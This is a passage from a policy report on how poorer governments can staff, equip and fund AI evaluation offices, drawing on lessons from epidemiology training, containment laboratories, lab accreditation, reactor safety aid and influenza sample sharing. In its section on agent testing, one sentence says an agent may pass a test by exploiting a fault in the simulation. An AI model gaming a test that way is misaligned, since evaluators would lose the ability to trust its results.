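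Earlier evaluations of TDR's schemes found fewer people abroad. Only 4 per cent of trainees had chosen to stay in a rich country, according to *Tracking the career development of scientists in low- and middle-income countries*. TDR accepted only people who had held a job for a year and whose employer promised in writing to keep that post, or an equivalent one, open. This promise binds the employer rather than the trainee, which seems fairer and easier to enforce, but it mainly affects whether trainees return. Fellows who come back do not necessarily stay long, according to *Benefits and barriers in a clinical research competency development scheme*.

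Training in a neighbouring country may be a good compromise. *Lessons learned from regional training of paediatric nephrology fellows in Africa* reports that all 27 African children's kidney specialists it covers went home for at least two years, and only two emigrated later. The group is small, and these doctors had hospital jobs to go back to.

### When emigration helps the country left behind

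Many economists think ministries worry too much about emigration. Emigrants often more than double their incomes, and a policy that ignores this gain treats them as government property. Evidence is also growing that the country they leave can benefit.

*Brain drain or brain gain?* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that can separate the effects of emigration from its causes. Its clearest case is nursing in the Philippines. When the United States offered more visas to foreign nurses after 2000, nine new Filipino nurses qualified for each additional one who emigrated. Better pay for Indian IT workers in the United States also led more people in India to learn computer science, and a 10 per cent rise in those earnings increased IT employment in India by 5.8 per cent.

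The mechanism works only if the prospect of emigrating persuades many more people to train than eventually leave, colleges expand to teach them, as private nursing schools did in the Philippines, and employers at home want the skill. All this takes years. When workers left eastern Europe for richer EU countries, productivity at firms in the countries they left fell by 6 per cent before the effect faded.

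Most of the evidence comes from large middle-income countries, and Batista and colleagues warn that small, poor ones may fare differently. They also cite evidence that emigration of doctors and nurses from 53 African countries did not substantially reduce the numbers at home. In Nigeria, the government randomly assigned new doctors to rural areas, and they greatly reduced infant deaths there. This suggests that the distribution of doctors within the country mattered more than the number abroad. Ministries in Uganda and Zimbabwe likewise lost far more epidemiologists to employers at home than to other countries.

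Foreign demand for programmers and data scientists could well increase their number in Kenya or Bangladesh, because employers everywhere want these skills and many people can learn them. It is much less likely to produce officials who know how a ministry buys software, how to get the software's logs, and which faults would hurt claimants. Few foreign employers want that knowledge, so the prospect of emigrating gives people little reason to acquire it. A ministry can therefore gain a larger pool of applicants from emigration and still lose the two people its office depends on.

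### The market for AI evaluators

Even rich governments struggle to match what AI companies pay. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute advertised technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service. Anthropic was then advertising research engineering posts in San Francisco from about $300,000 a year, not counting shares, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

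A ministry in Lusaka usually competes for staff with banks, telephone companies, donors' digital projects and, increasingly, foreign firms that hire remotely. If the ministry pays $800 a month and a remote contract pays $3,000, a good evaluator can leave the ministry without moving, and migration statistics won't record the loss.

Stanford's 2025 AI Index estimated from LinkedIn profiles that in 2024 India had a net loss of about 1.5 people with AI skills per 10,000 LinkedIn members, while the United Arab Emirates had a net gain of about four. LinkedIn publishes such figures only for countries where enough people use it, which leaves out most low-income states. Rich governments have also begun to compete for researchers. TribLive reported in 2026 that Canada had announced a $1.2 billion, twelve-year programme and the EU a €500 million one, mainly to attract scientists from the United States.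 Scientists from poorer countries may well take some of those posts.

AI safety fellowships also draw people abroad. Their pull is smaller, but they recruit the people a new institute wants to hire. MATS, the best-known programme, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months, mostly in Berkeley and London. Anthropic's fellowship has required permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, which excludes most people in lower-resource states. MATS judges itself largely by how many alumni go on to work in AI safety. That is sensible for a research programme, but it means that a fellow who leaves Nairobi for good to work in the field counts as a success. The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains African researchers at home and is closer to the epidemiologists' model, though its fellows do research rather than work for a ministry.

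A fellowship abroad can be a good investment for a government if the fellow has a post to return to. Funders could make that a condition, as TDR did. They could also publish how many alumni are in their home country three and seven years later, and in what kinds of jobs.

### Comparing the remedies

Ministries and donors have five main ways to keep staff, and good evidence on none of them for AI.

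| Remedy | Evidence | Cost | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in post | Most epidemiologists stay in the country, fewer in the ministry; no fair comparison group | Supervisors' time, and the trainee's usual work | Trainees drop out when work piles up |
| Joint university appointment | Epidemiology graduates who teach part-time; nobody has tested this separately | Part of a second salary | The university may get the better half of the week |
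| Return bond or guaranteed post | Few TDR trainees stayed abroad at first; weak on later years | Low | A bond mostly holds people with poor alternatives |
| Salary supplement | Soros's grants kept scientists in science where they had few alternatives | High, every year | Resentment among colleagues; a cliff when the money stops |
| Role for emigrants | Returning African scientists raised colleagues' output; little on advice from abroad | Low | Conflicts of interest if the adviser works for an AI company |

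Return bonds require trainees to repay the cost of a course if they leave early. They are popular because they cost the state almost nothing, but they work least well on the people it most wants to keep, because the companies that hire the best trainees will pay the bond for them. A bond of $10,000 is more than a year's pay for an official on $800 a month but less than two weeks' pay for an engineer on $300,000 a year.

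Salary supplements can cost more than they save in training. Suppose that paying each of six evaluators an extra $1,000 a month cuts annual turnover from 25 to 10 per cent. The supplements cost $72,000 a year, and the office trains an average of 0.6 replacements a year instead of 1.5. The savings on training cover the supplements only if training one evaluator costs at least $80,000. Keeping experienced staff may still justify the expense, but a cheaper option is to supplement only the two or three posts that are hardest to fill, and to agree at the start who will pay after the donor leaves.

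Emigrants can help in a limited role. Batista and colleagues cite a study in which the return of a US-trained African scientist raised publications by 12 per cent among colleagues who had never left. An engineer in London who reviews the office's test plans for a few hours a month might bring some of the same benefit. But an emigrant who runs the tests is doing the office's work for it, as a foreign expert would.

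On-the-job training is the best starting point, mainly because trainees do useful work from the first month and the people it attracts already have reasons to stay. An AI office could recruit people who have been in government for at least two years, such as auditors, statisticians and data protection investigators, whose employers guarantee them a post as an evaluator, with its own grade. They would spend a quarter of their time in class and the rest checking a system before a ministry buys it, investigating a complaint and helping with a language test. Every month they would present the work to senior officials. Someone else has to take over part of their old job, or they will drop out.

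Supervisors are the scarce input. A first cohort will need outside mentors, so it should be small, perhaps four people, and two of them should be good enough to mentor the next. With six staff and 25 per cent turnover, the office needs only one or two recruits a year. The others can go back to the auditor general, the procurement authority or a university, where the office will need people who understand its findings. Some will later move to banks and software vendors. Those who join vendors should be barred from sales to their old ministry for about a year, but a longer ban would put off applicants.

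The office should also be prepared to lose its best person at short notice. At least two people should know each system under test, and the files should contain enough data, code and notes for a newcomer to repeat the last check. When somebody leaves, the office should record where they went (a company at home, a donor's project or abroad) and what they earned before and after. If most of those who leave go to donors' projects, the donors could agree not to outbid the ministry, which would cost less than any salary supplement.

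## Laboratories, test equipment and computing power

Evaluators who stay in their jobs still need equipment. This is probably the easiest thing for a donor to give, because a purchase has a known end date and ministers can open a new building. The running costs come later and usually fall on the government that accepted the gift. Laboratories for dangerous germs, several of which the United States paid for in former Soviet countries, show most clearly how large those costs can be.

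### What a containment laboratory needs every year

Biologists traditionally sort laboratories into four biosafety levels. Level 1 is an ordinary bench for organisms that rarely make healthy people ill. Level 2 adds protective cabinets and restricted access, and is enough for most hospital testing. Level 3 is for germs that can spread through the air and cause serious disease, such as tuberculosis bacteria. Level 4 is for germs that often kill, such as Ebola. "High containment" means levels 3 and 4.

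In a level 3 laboratory, fans keep air flowing inwards, from cleaner rooms to dirtier ones, and filters catch germs before the air leaves the building. *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness*, a 2025 paper on Brazil, lists the requirements, including a separate air-conditioning system, airflow alarms and a dedicated emergency power supply. If the power fails and the generator has no fuel, the room no longer contains germs safely. The laboratory therefore needs electricity and fuel all year, new filters, spare parts for fans and freezers, staff who know what each alarm means, and an engineer to certify the airflow.

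*Feasibility of establishing a biosafety level 3 tuberculosis culture laboratory* (Ssengooba, Gelderbloem and colleagues, 2015) describes a room of 4.5 by 6.5 metres that Makerere University in Kampala, Uganda, built for tuberculosis vaccine studies with money from the Aeras foundation. Construction cost about $130,000 in 2009, and equipment and glassware another $265,000. Reagents and other consumables for the first year cost $135,000, more than construction, excluding salaries and power. The university decided against a prefabricated laboratory because the electricity was unstable and it doubted that anyone local could repair one. A South African company certifies the ventilation every year.

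The vaccine studies ended in 2011, and Aeras paid for one more year. The number of cultures fell from 10,242 in 2011 to 2,712 in 2012. The laboratory stayed open by charging other research groups a fee for each test, which also covered maintenance and some salaries, and it continued to do well in outside quality checks. But it depended on research grants, and the staff found the ventilation hard to maintain. Ssengooba and colleagues include people from the laboratory and from Aeras, so their account of the difficulties is more convincing than their conclusion that such laboratories are feasible.

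### Georgia and Kazakhstan

The United States paid for much larger laboratories in Georgia and Kazakhstan as part of cooperative threat reduction. Both house national collections of dangerous germs, including some that Soviet plague stations gathered. The Georgian prime minister called his country's laboratory, the Lugar Center, a $100 million investment when it opened, Civil.ge reported. The Georgian government took it over in 2013, according to Agenda.ge.

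*NCDC / Lugar Center Capacities and Current Activities* (Imnadze, 2021), a presentation by an official of Georgia's disease control centre, gives the laboratory's funding for 2017.

| Item | Lari | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 1,613,894 | 17% |
| Operating costs | 1,412,400 | 15% |
| Security | 420,000 | 4% |
| Laboratory supplies | 394,566 | 4% |
| Research and other projects | 5,636,351 | 59% |
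| Total | 9,477,211 | 100% |

The Lugar Laboratory's total budget was about $3.8 million. Without the projects, the laboratory cost about $1.5 million to keep open. Most of its project partners were foreign, including the US Defense Department and the EU, so it could lose the largest part of its budget for political reasons. In 2024 the United States suspended some of this funding, according to sakartvelosambebi.ge's *US suspends funding for Lugar Laboratory and NCDC projects minister confirms*.

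The laboratory employed 61 scientists but only one engineer, and a contractor supplied 14 more engineers. It also had 33 police guards. Altogether, 68 people supported the 61 scientists, so a donor that trains only scientists for such a laboratory trains less than half the staff required.

The animal unit failed level 3 certification because of faults in the cage-washing area, floor joints, wall coverings and seals. Staff used it for blood tests and preparing field samples. Imnadze reported no need for more level 3 space in the near future, so the donor had paid for more containment than the country needed.

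Kazakhstan's Central Reference Laboratory in Almaty cost $102 million, and the government took it over in September 2017. Only an estimate of its running costs is available. *Significance of High-Containment Biological Laboratories Performing Work During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Yeh, Tabynov and colleagues, 2021) puts maintenance at $10–15 million a year, based on a rule of thumb that annual upkeep costs 10 to 15 per cent of construction. If the rule is right, maintenance costs as much as the building every seven to ten years.

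Georgia's figures don't fit the rule, because the laboratory's whole budget, including research, was less than 4 per cent of $100 million. The $100 million may include training and other work besides the building, salaries in Georgia are low, and donors may have paid for some repairs directly. The laboratory may also have been putting off maintenance, which saves money until something expensive breaks. The budget doesn't show which of these explanations is right, so a finance ministry that is offered such a building should ask for the accounts of a similar one.

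More than 100 specialists have trained at Kazakhstan's laboratory, and researchers used its animal unit in 2020 to test Covid-19 vaccines. The health ministry's institute runs the laboratory and gives the agriculture and education ministries space without rent, so other ministries benefit but the health ministry has to find the money. Yeh and colleagues conclude that investment in such laboratories appears justified, but several of these researchers work for the institutions they describe, and their evidence from Kazakhstan covers less than four years of local operation.

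### From fixed levels to measures that match the risk

Experts had criticised the export of expensive containment laboratories for years. Dickmann, Sheeley and Lightfoot (2015), in *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, reported on workshops at Chatham House, a British policy institute, where participants noted that the countries with the most dangerous germs in circulation often have unreliable water and electricity, while the countries with the best containment have few of these germs. The participants concluded that copying rich countries' laboratories was not sustainable. They were a few dozen specialists who had not tested their alternative, but the experience of Uganda and Georgia fits their conclusion.

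WHO's guidance had unintentionally encouraged the copying. Earlier editions of its manual put germs into four risk groups and laboratories into four levels, and readers concluded that a germ in group 3 always needed a level 3 laboratory. WHO called this a misconception in its *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020). The danger also depends on what staff do with the germ and how competent they are. For example, a sealed tube of infected blood is much less dangerous than a flask in which someone is growing the same virus.

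The new manual starts with a risk assessment. Every laboratory has to meet a set of core requirements, such as good technique, protective clothing and safe waste disposal. If the assessment shows that these are not enough, the laboratory adds heightened control measures for the task. Only a few kinds of work need maximum containment. The assessment also covers whether the laboratory has the resources to maintain a measure as well as obtain it, which would rule out a ventilation system that nobody in the country can service.

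This suits poorer laboratories for three reasons. First, money goes to the tasks that are dangerous. Second, modern tests detect a germ's genetic material without anyone having to grow it, so simple rooms can be used for more diagnosis. For example, WHO (2021) pointed out that people did rapid Covid-19 tests outside laboratories, while growing the virus required heightened measures. Third, most recent laboratory infections came from human mistakes rather than equipment failures, so WHO argued that a laboratory is "only as good as its least competent worker". Training may therefore prevent more infections than another air filter would. *The Biosafety Research Road Map* adds that unnecessary measures can distract staff and that very sophisticated equipment may increase the risk.

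Taiwan's response to Covid-19 shows how matching safety measures to risk can expand capacity. It began with three government laboratories and eight medical centres with biosafety level 3 facilities, which together could do 500 tests a day. Yeh and colleagues report that 34 of the next 37 laboratories it recruited were level 2 with added negative air pressure. Capacity reached 7,342 tests a day with 60 laboratories. Taiwan is rich and had prepared for years, but a poorer country would have even more reason to avoid building dozens of level 3 laboratories.

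However, judging risk takes skill, and the laboratories with the least money often have the fewest people who can do it. An inspector can easily check whether a laboratory has a second door, but it is much harder to check whether the staff were right to decide against one. A director who is short of money might also skew risk assessments toward the cheapest option. Fixed levels are wasteful, but they leave less room for this. A sensible compromise is for a national reference laboratory to publish worked assessments of common tests, which smaller laboratories can adopt unless their circumstances differ.

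An AI office can make the same mistake by deciding that it needs a computing cluster. Most of its work requires only a paid account for testing commercial models and a laptop, with an encrypted disk if it stores records about real people. Running a model with published weights requires graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing), which the office can rent by the hour. Testing whether an AI agent can break into computers requires a network with no connection to real systems. Such a network is the closest equivalent in AI evaluation to a high-containment laboratory, and few offices will need their own.

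### Getting more from the equipment already there

Between 2010 and 2013, 617 medical laboratories in 47 countries joined Strengthening Laboratory Management Toward Accreditation (SLMTA), a programme that grew out of American HIV funding and gave them training and mentoring instead of new buildings. Managers attend three workshops over about a year. After each one, they fix problems in their own laboratories with existing resources and visits from mentors. They might reorganise the stockroom so that reagents no longer run out, or start a log of equipment faults.

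Auditors score each laboratory before and after using the Stepwise Laboratory Quality Improvement Process Towards Accreditation (SLIPTA), a 111-item checklist from the WHO's regional office for Africa. A score below 55 per cent earns no stars, 55 per cent earns one, and 95 per cent earns all five. A laboratory with five stars should be close to meeting ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories.

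*Evidence from 617 laboratories in 47 countries for SLMTA-driven improvement* (Yao and Luman, 2014) reports that the 302 laboratories that had finished the SLMTA programme raised their average audit score from 39 to 64 per cent in about 16 months. The share with no stars fell from 85 to 30 per cent. Of the 92 laboratories audited again, typically 11 months after finishing, 62 per cent had improved further.

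These results are good evidence that laboratories improved on what the checklist measures, but weaker evidence about patients' test results. The checklist mainly covers management and record-keeping, and a programme that trains people on a checklist should raise their scores on it. There was no comparison group, and the 92 laboratories with later audits may have been the best supported. Yao and Luman worked for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helped create the programme. Results also varied greatly between countries. In Nigeria's first group the median score rose from 63 to 90 per cent, while in Malawi's it rose from 38 to 48, and 19 of the 27 laboratories still had no stars.

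Accreditation is a harder test because an outside body awards it. By September 2014 only six SLMTA laboratories had it. Tanzania's first 12 laboratories doubled their median score, from 30 to 62 per cent, yet the country had just three accredited SLMTA laboratories by 2018. The health ministry then reviewed the programme and found that staff were struggling with four tasks:

1. finding the root cause of an error
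2. correcting it
3. auditing their own work
4. checking that a new test method works

The revised programme was shortened to nine months but added three weeks of intensive training on these tasks. It also gave laboratories standard documents to adapt, and invited hospitals to apply instead of choosing them. *Strengthening laboratory management towards accreditation in Tanzania* (Torokaa, Massambu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47 more laboratories had gained accreditation by 2023. Among laboratories with at least three stars, the share that went on to accreditation rose from 3 of 17 to 47 of 64.

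The redesign probably helped, but it doesn't explain all of the success, since some of the laboratories had already been in the programme for years and Tanzania had more trained mentors by then. Success was also concentrated in bigger hospitals. Of the 28 regional referral hospitals in the programme, 24 had accredited laboratories, compared with 15 of the 81 district hospitals, where more patients are likely to go first.

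The programme's full cost is uncertain. *Weighing the costs*, a study of the programme in Zimbabwe, left out salaries, vehicles, overheads and the improvement projects, which the laboratories paid for themselves. Training can't replace containment, and growing plague bacteria in a district hospital would be unsafe however well trained the staff were. Most patients, however, need accurate routine tests.

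Management training has limits, since it cannot repair broken equipment. *Working toward a sustainable laboratory quality improvement programme through country ownership* reports that six laboratories in Mozambique gained more than 40 percentage points in purchasing, customer service and correcting errors, but less than 15 in equipment, facilities and safety, information management, and internal audit. SLIPTA also grew more slowly than planned. WHO's African region hoped to enrol 2,500 laboratories in it by 2020, but auditors had assessed only 314 by April 2019, of which three had five stars, according to *Review of the Stepwise Laboratory Quality Improvement Process Towards Accreditation (SLIPTA)*.

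An AI office could borrow the design almost unchanged. Its checklist might cover whether a colleague can repeat last month's test from the files alone, whether the records identify the exact version of each model, who has seen the secret test questions, and whether the paid account has a spending limit. An office can fix most failures on these checks in a few weeks without new hardware. Tanzania's experience suggests going back after a few years to see which tasks staff still find hard, and revising the course to address them.

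### Sharing a laboratory between countries

Some equipment is too expensive for every country to have its own. Gabon has one of Africa's few laboratories for the most dangerous viruses, at a research centre in Franceville. The oil company Total Gabon and the Gabonese government paid for it. Yeh and colleagues report that since 1997 the centre has diagnosed almost all suspected outbreaks of Ebola and similar diseases in Central Africa. This serves the region well, but it also makes the region dependent on very few people, because only four have permission to enter the highest-containment rooms.

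The IAEA's regional centres in Africa spread the work more widely. Under a cooperative agreement known as AFRA, the agency's African members designate existing institutes as regional centres for particular subjects, such as radiation protection or the maintenance of nuclear instruments. Algeria, Ghana and Morocco host the IAEA's postgraduate course in radiation protection for the region. The institutes already have staff, buildings and a national budget, so visitors come to a place that already works. However, neighbouring countries depend on the host, whose government can cut the institute's budget without consulting them.

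The Lugar Center has taken on a similar role. According to the CDC, its American partner, the center checks other laboratories' ability to detect drug-resistant infections and hosts a regional network on genetic sequencing of germs. This work may be a better use of an expensive building than responding to the rare emergencies that justified it.

In 2010 the EU launched a more ambitious programme, its Centres of Excellence for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Each region has a secretariat, and each country has a national team that assesses its needs and proposes projects with its neighbours. Despite the name, the centres are not laboratories. In 2014 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, found that the approach had potential but was complicated, and it called for projects to start faster. In a second review in 2018, the auditors concluded that the initiative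 had helped to reduce risks, but that the European Commission was still not ranking projects well enough by risk and had no good indicators for judging the initiative as a whole.

Gabon's laboratory has a clear job, and anyone can count the outbreaks it has diagnosed, but it relies on very few people. The EU's network is harder for any one government to wreck, but after eight years the auditors could not say how much it had achieved. A shared AI facility should start with a specific service, such as running a set of language tests for its members every three months, and add meetings and strategies later.

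### Cloud credits, owned hardware and regional pools

Participants at the Bridgetown summit of November 2026 proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies together give countries a basic level of computing power through regional pools of GPUs, Xinhua reported. The summit's Call to Action urged them to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, according to allAfrica. None of these proposals has an agreed budget, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so others will have to raise the money.

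An office can get GPUs in three ways: through a pool, through cloud credits that let it use a company's computers free of charge up to a limit, or by buying a server.

| | Cloud credits | Owned server | Regional pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at the start | None | High | Low for each member |
| Cost later | Full price once credits run out | Power, cooling, repairs, an engineer | Fees, or a subsidy from the host |
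| Best for | Occasional tests of large open models | Confidential records and constant use | Large tests that several countries need |
| Main weakness | Expiry dates and the provider's conditions | Stands idle, then goes out of date | Queues, and limits on moving data abroad |

Whether a server is worth buying depends mostly on how much the office will use it. Suppose one with eight data-centre GPUs costs $300,000 and lasts four years, or $75,000 a year. Running it day and night at 10 kilowatts uses 87,600 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $13,000 at 15 cents each. If spare parts and part of an engineer's time cost another $20,000, the total is $108,000 a year. If renting the same eight GPUs costs $24 an hour, buying is cheaper only if the office uses them for more than 4,500 hours a year, just over half the time.

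A six-person office might use the server for 500 hours, which would cost $12,000 to rent. At these rounded prices, which will change, the office would need to use it about nine times as much before buying made sense. Annual upkeep in this example is 11 per cent of the purchase price, close to the rule of thumb for high-containment laboratories, although the server would be outdated after four years and a laboratory lasts for decades.

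Confidentiality is the best reason for a state to own some computing hardware. A health ministry may be unable to send patients' records to a company abroad or to a shared computing pool in a neighbouring country, even if the law allows it to test an AI system on those records domestically. A good workstation costing a few thousand dollars is enough for most such tests.

Cloud credits are a good way to begin, but an office may build its routine around free computing and then have to find the full price in its second or third year, much as Makerere did when Aeras left. The company that gives the credits may also sell the models the office is testing, so control over access matters as well as price. An office that accepts credits should record what each test would have cost without them, so its next budget request can include the real figure.

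A regional pool would be most useful for large open models, which need many GPUs at once but not every day. It should probably start at an existing computing centre with reliable power and its own engineers, such as South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing in Cape Town, just as the IAEA's African centres started from working institutes. Members would need to agree beforehand who goes first when two countries want the machines in the same week, because a government facing an urgent problem will not wait behind a university project.

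More GPUs would do little for tests of commercial models, though, since those run on their developers' own computers.

### What a language test costs

Graders' time is the main cost of testing AI models in several languages, and using the models adds little. For example, an office that writes 5,000 prompts in each of three languages and puts each prompt to four commercial models gets 60,000 answers. Companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word in English. If each prompt and answer together take 1,000 tokens, at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the models cost $600.

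Reading the answers at two minutes each takes 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's work. The table uses a pay rate of $5 an hour, roughly $800 a month, and adds five minutes to write or adapt each prompt and a second reading of one answer in ten.

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers | 60 million tokens | $600 |
| Writing and adapting prompts | 15,000 prompts, 1,250 hours | $6,250 |
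| Reading every answer | 60,000 answers, 2,000 hours | $10,000 |
| Second reading | 6,000 answers, 200 hours | $1,000 |
| Total | | $17,850 |

Running the models accounts for about 3 per cent of the cost. Models often split text in less common languages into more tokens, but even if this tripled the bill to $1,800, people would still cost almost ten times as much, and far more if doctors had to judge the answers. GPUs or credits from a donor would therefore solve only a small part of this office's problem. Paying two nurses and a teacher to read answers for four months would help much more.

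The easiest saving is to ask fewer questions. If a model gets 10 per cent of answers wrong, a test of 5,000 random questions measures that rate to within about 0.8 percentage points, and a test of 1,000 to within about 1.9. Few ministries would decide differently because of that gap, and the smaller test cuts the first reading from 2,000 hours to 400. The larger test is justified when the office wants separate results for many topics or is looking for rare but dangerous answers.

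Alternatively, a second AI model could grade the answers for a few hundred dollars more. But the grader may be weakest in the languages the office is testing, and might mark a fluent wrong answer as correct. Staff can check this by grading a random sample of, say, 500 answers in each language and comparing their marks with the model's. If the marks agree well in Kiswahili but badly in Luo, the model can grade the Kiswahili answers and people can grade the rest.

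### Why tests of AI agents cost far more

A chatbot test ends after one answer. An agent that has to complete a task, such as finding a fraudulent payment in a company's accounts, may take a hundred steps. At each step the model normally reads everything that has happened so far, so the amount of reading grows much faster than the number of steps. If each step adds k tokens, a task of n steps requires the model to process

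k × n(n + 1) / 2 tokens

An agent that takes 100 steps of 2,000 tokens each, and rereads all its earlier steps every time, processes 10.1 million tokens. At $10 per million tokens, a single attempt costs $101. Agents succeed on some attempts and fail on others, so testers repeat each task. A test with 100 tasks, five attempts at each and four models has 2,000 attempts and would cost about $202,000, more than 300 times the cost of the 60,000 chatbot answers.

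Companies usually charge much less for text that the model has already read. With a 90 per cent discount on that text, an attempt costs about $12 and the whole test about $24,000. A small office could spend its yearly budget on one test, or eight times as much if it sets up the discount wrongly. To estimate the total, it should first run a handful of attempts and multiply their average cost by the number planned.

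The models are only part of the cost of testing AI agents. Each task needs a simulated environment, such as a fake bank with customers, accounts and a working website, and software that resets everything after each attempt. If an engineer needs three days to build a task, 100 tasks take 300 working days, well over a year. Staff must also review what the agents did, because an agent may pass by exploiting a fault in the simulation or fail because the fake website crashed. At half an hour per attempt, reviewing 2,000 attempts takes another 1,000 hours. If the test involves hacking, the environment must also keep the agent away from real computers, because a mistake could harm someone outside the test.

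Most of these costs are worth sharing, since one simulated bank can serve many countries. Because frauds differ from place to place, ten offices could each write ten tasks about frauds they know and run all 100 on a regional pool. Writing the tasks would take one engineer in each office about a month and a half. The pool would need at least two engineers of its own to keep the simulated banks working between tests, and its members should agree on who pays these engineers before ordering the GPUs.

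## Who designs, runs and publishes a joint evaluation

Ten offices that share a simulated bank have to agree on who runs the tests, who decides what counts as a failure and who may publish the scores. Adan and colleagues divide this power into design authority, which is the power to decide what an evaluation tests and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which is control of the computing power, data, funding and model access that the evaluation needs. A partner can hold one without the other, and similar divisions caused trouble earlier in reactor safety and influenza research.

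### Reactor safety aid from the EU

In the 1990s the EU paid for safety work at Soviet-designed reactors through two programmes, Phare for central Europe and Tacis for the former Soviet Union. The European Commission held the budget and signed the contracts, mainly with Western European firms. Western electricity companies sent engineers to the plants, and Western regulators advised their counterparts in the recipient countries. The governments that owned the reactors could make requests but controlled little of the money.

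The European Court of Auditors' *Special Report No 25/98 concerning operations undertaken by the European Union* (1999) covered the EU's nuclear safety work in the east from 1990 to 1997. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *EU's eastern safety work attacked*, the auditors found that the Commission had spent less than half of the ECU 850 million (about $980 million) set aside for the work, and had wasted much of what it spent. The court's president, Bernhard Friedmann, told the European Parliament that, as of late 1997, it was impossible to judge whether the reactors had become safer.

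WISE (1998), an anti-nuclear group, reported this as a finding that the programmes had failed to improve safety, but the president had said only that nobody could tell whether they had. CORDIS's *Commission and Court of Auditors differ over nuclear safety* reports that the Commission accepted some of the criticism, disputed the rest and pointed to the difficult conditions. Western suppliers also caused some of the delay because they feared lawsuits if a reactor they had worked on had an accident.

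If nobody could tell after eight years whether the reactors were safer, it would have been even harder to tell what the local regulators had learned, since knowledge is harder to inspect than equipment. If the regulators had led some of the safety assessments themselves, auditors could at least have read their reports. A later audit of EU nuclear safety aid again found weak monitoring and no up-to-date strategy, according to World Nuclear News' *EC needs strategy in efforts to improve global nuclear safety, say auditors*.

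### Indonesia's influenza samples

For decades, countries had sent influenza samples to WHO-linked laboratories, which studied them and passed suitable strains to vaccine companies. In early 2007 Indonesia, where H5N1 bird flu had killed more people than in any other country, stopped sending its samples. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Rich countries had already reserved much of the vaccine that factories could make in a pandemic, so Indonesians would have been among the last to get it.

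Withholding the samples put other countries at risk, because laboratories need fresh ones to see how a virus is changing. But it also led governments to negotiate, and in May 2011 they adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which attaches two standard contracts to the samples.

Laboratories in the WHO's network agree to involve scientists from the country of origin in their research, credit them in publications and not seek patents on the samples. Companies sign a different contract before they receive any samples. A vaccine maker must choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO as it comes off the production line, or reserving at least 10 per cent for the WHO at an affordable price. Companies that use the network also pay it a total of about $28 million a year, most of which goes to preparing poorer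 countries for a pandemic.

The last influenza pandemic was in 2009, so the vaccine commitments have never been tested in a pandemic. The framework also covers only influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. It was written with physical samples in mind, but a company can now start work on a vaccine from a downloaded genetic sequence.

Governments are trying to settle these questions for other diseases. WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but without its annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them, and states cannot sign it until the annex is ready. In May 2026 members gave themselves another year to finish it. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, compares the two proposed models, one from the African states and one from the EU. Both include a network of laboratories and binding contracts, but they differ on where samples and data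 should be kept, who may use them and when the duty to share benefits begins. More than 80 states have proposed full standard contracts. The alternative is to set only minimum terms and let the WHO negotiate with each manufacturer.

A round of talks on the PABS annex to the Pandemic Agreement ended without consensus in September 2026, and governments had still not decided whether to leave out influenza, which has its own framework (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). In November they repeated that they would finish the annex by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

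In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) makes a good argument against attaching duties to the supply of virus samples. A company can often get the same virus from another country, so controlling one supply gives a government little reliable leverage. Love, who works for a group that campaigns on access to medicines, would rather impose the duties when governments authorise and buy the vaccine. The argument is at least as strong for AI test data, which anyone can copy.

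### The International Network

Joint testing of AI models started among rich countries. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, where its members signed a mission statement and allocated more than $11 million to research on AI-generated content (Jackson, 2024, *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

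Members also have national aims. NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US member, wrote that its centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026). Such aims are normal in international bodies, and they give a small member good reason to get its own terms in writing.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance on good practice, *Best Practice* (2026), in July, when members met in Seoul. The guidance covers tests that software or another AI model scores automatically. It recommends that evaluators score every model in the same way, although they may need different prompts to get the best performance from each. They should adjust those prompts on different questions from the ones they use for the reported results. It also recommends checking an AI judge's scores against those of human markers.

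This advice would help a new office run tests that others have written. It doesn't cover how to write new tests, test AI agents or interpret results, and it leaves open what evaluators with little money should do first. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the French member suggests asking which decision a test would inform and what result would change that decision.

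### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint tests, and the division of work was different in each.

In the pilot in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's test, 94.8 in Britain's and 96.4 in the United States'. The teams then compared code and logs. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) attributes the gap to how each team's software read the model's answers and to limits on answer length. After the correction, the score in Singapore's test was 96.2.

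On a reading test, scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, this time because the American team had put more work into its prompts, not because of a mistake. Whoever writes the prompts can therefore move a score by nine points without changing the model.

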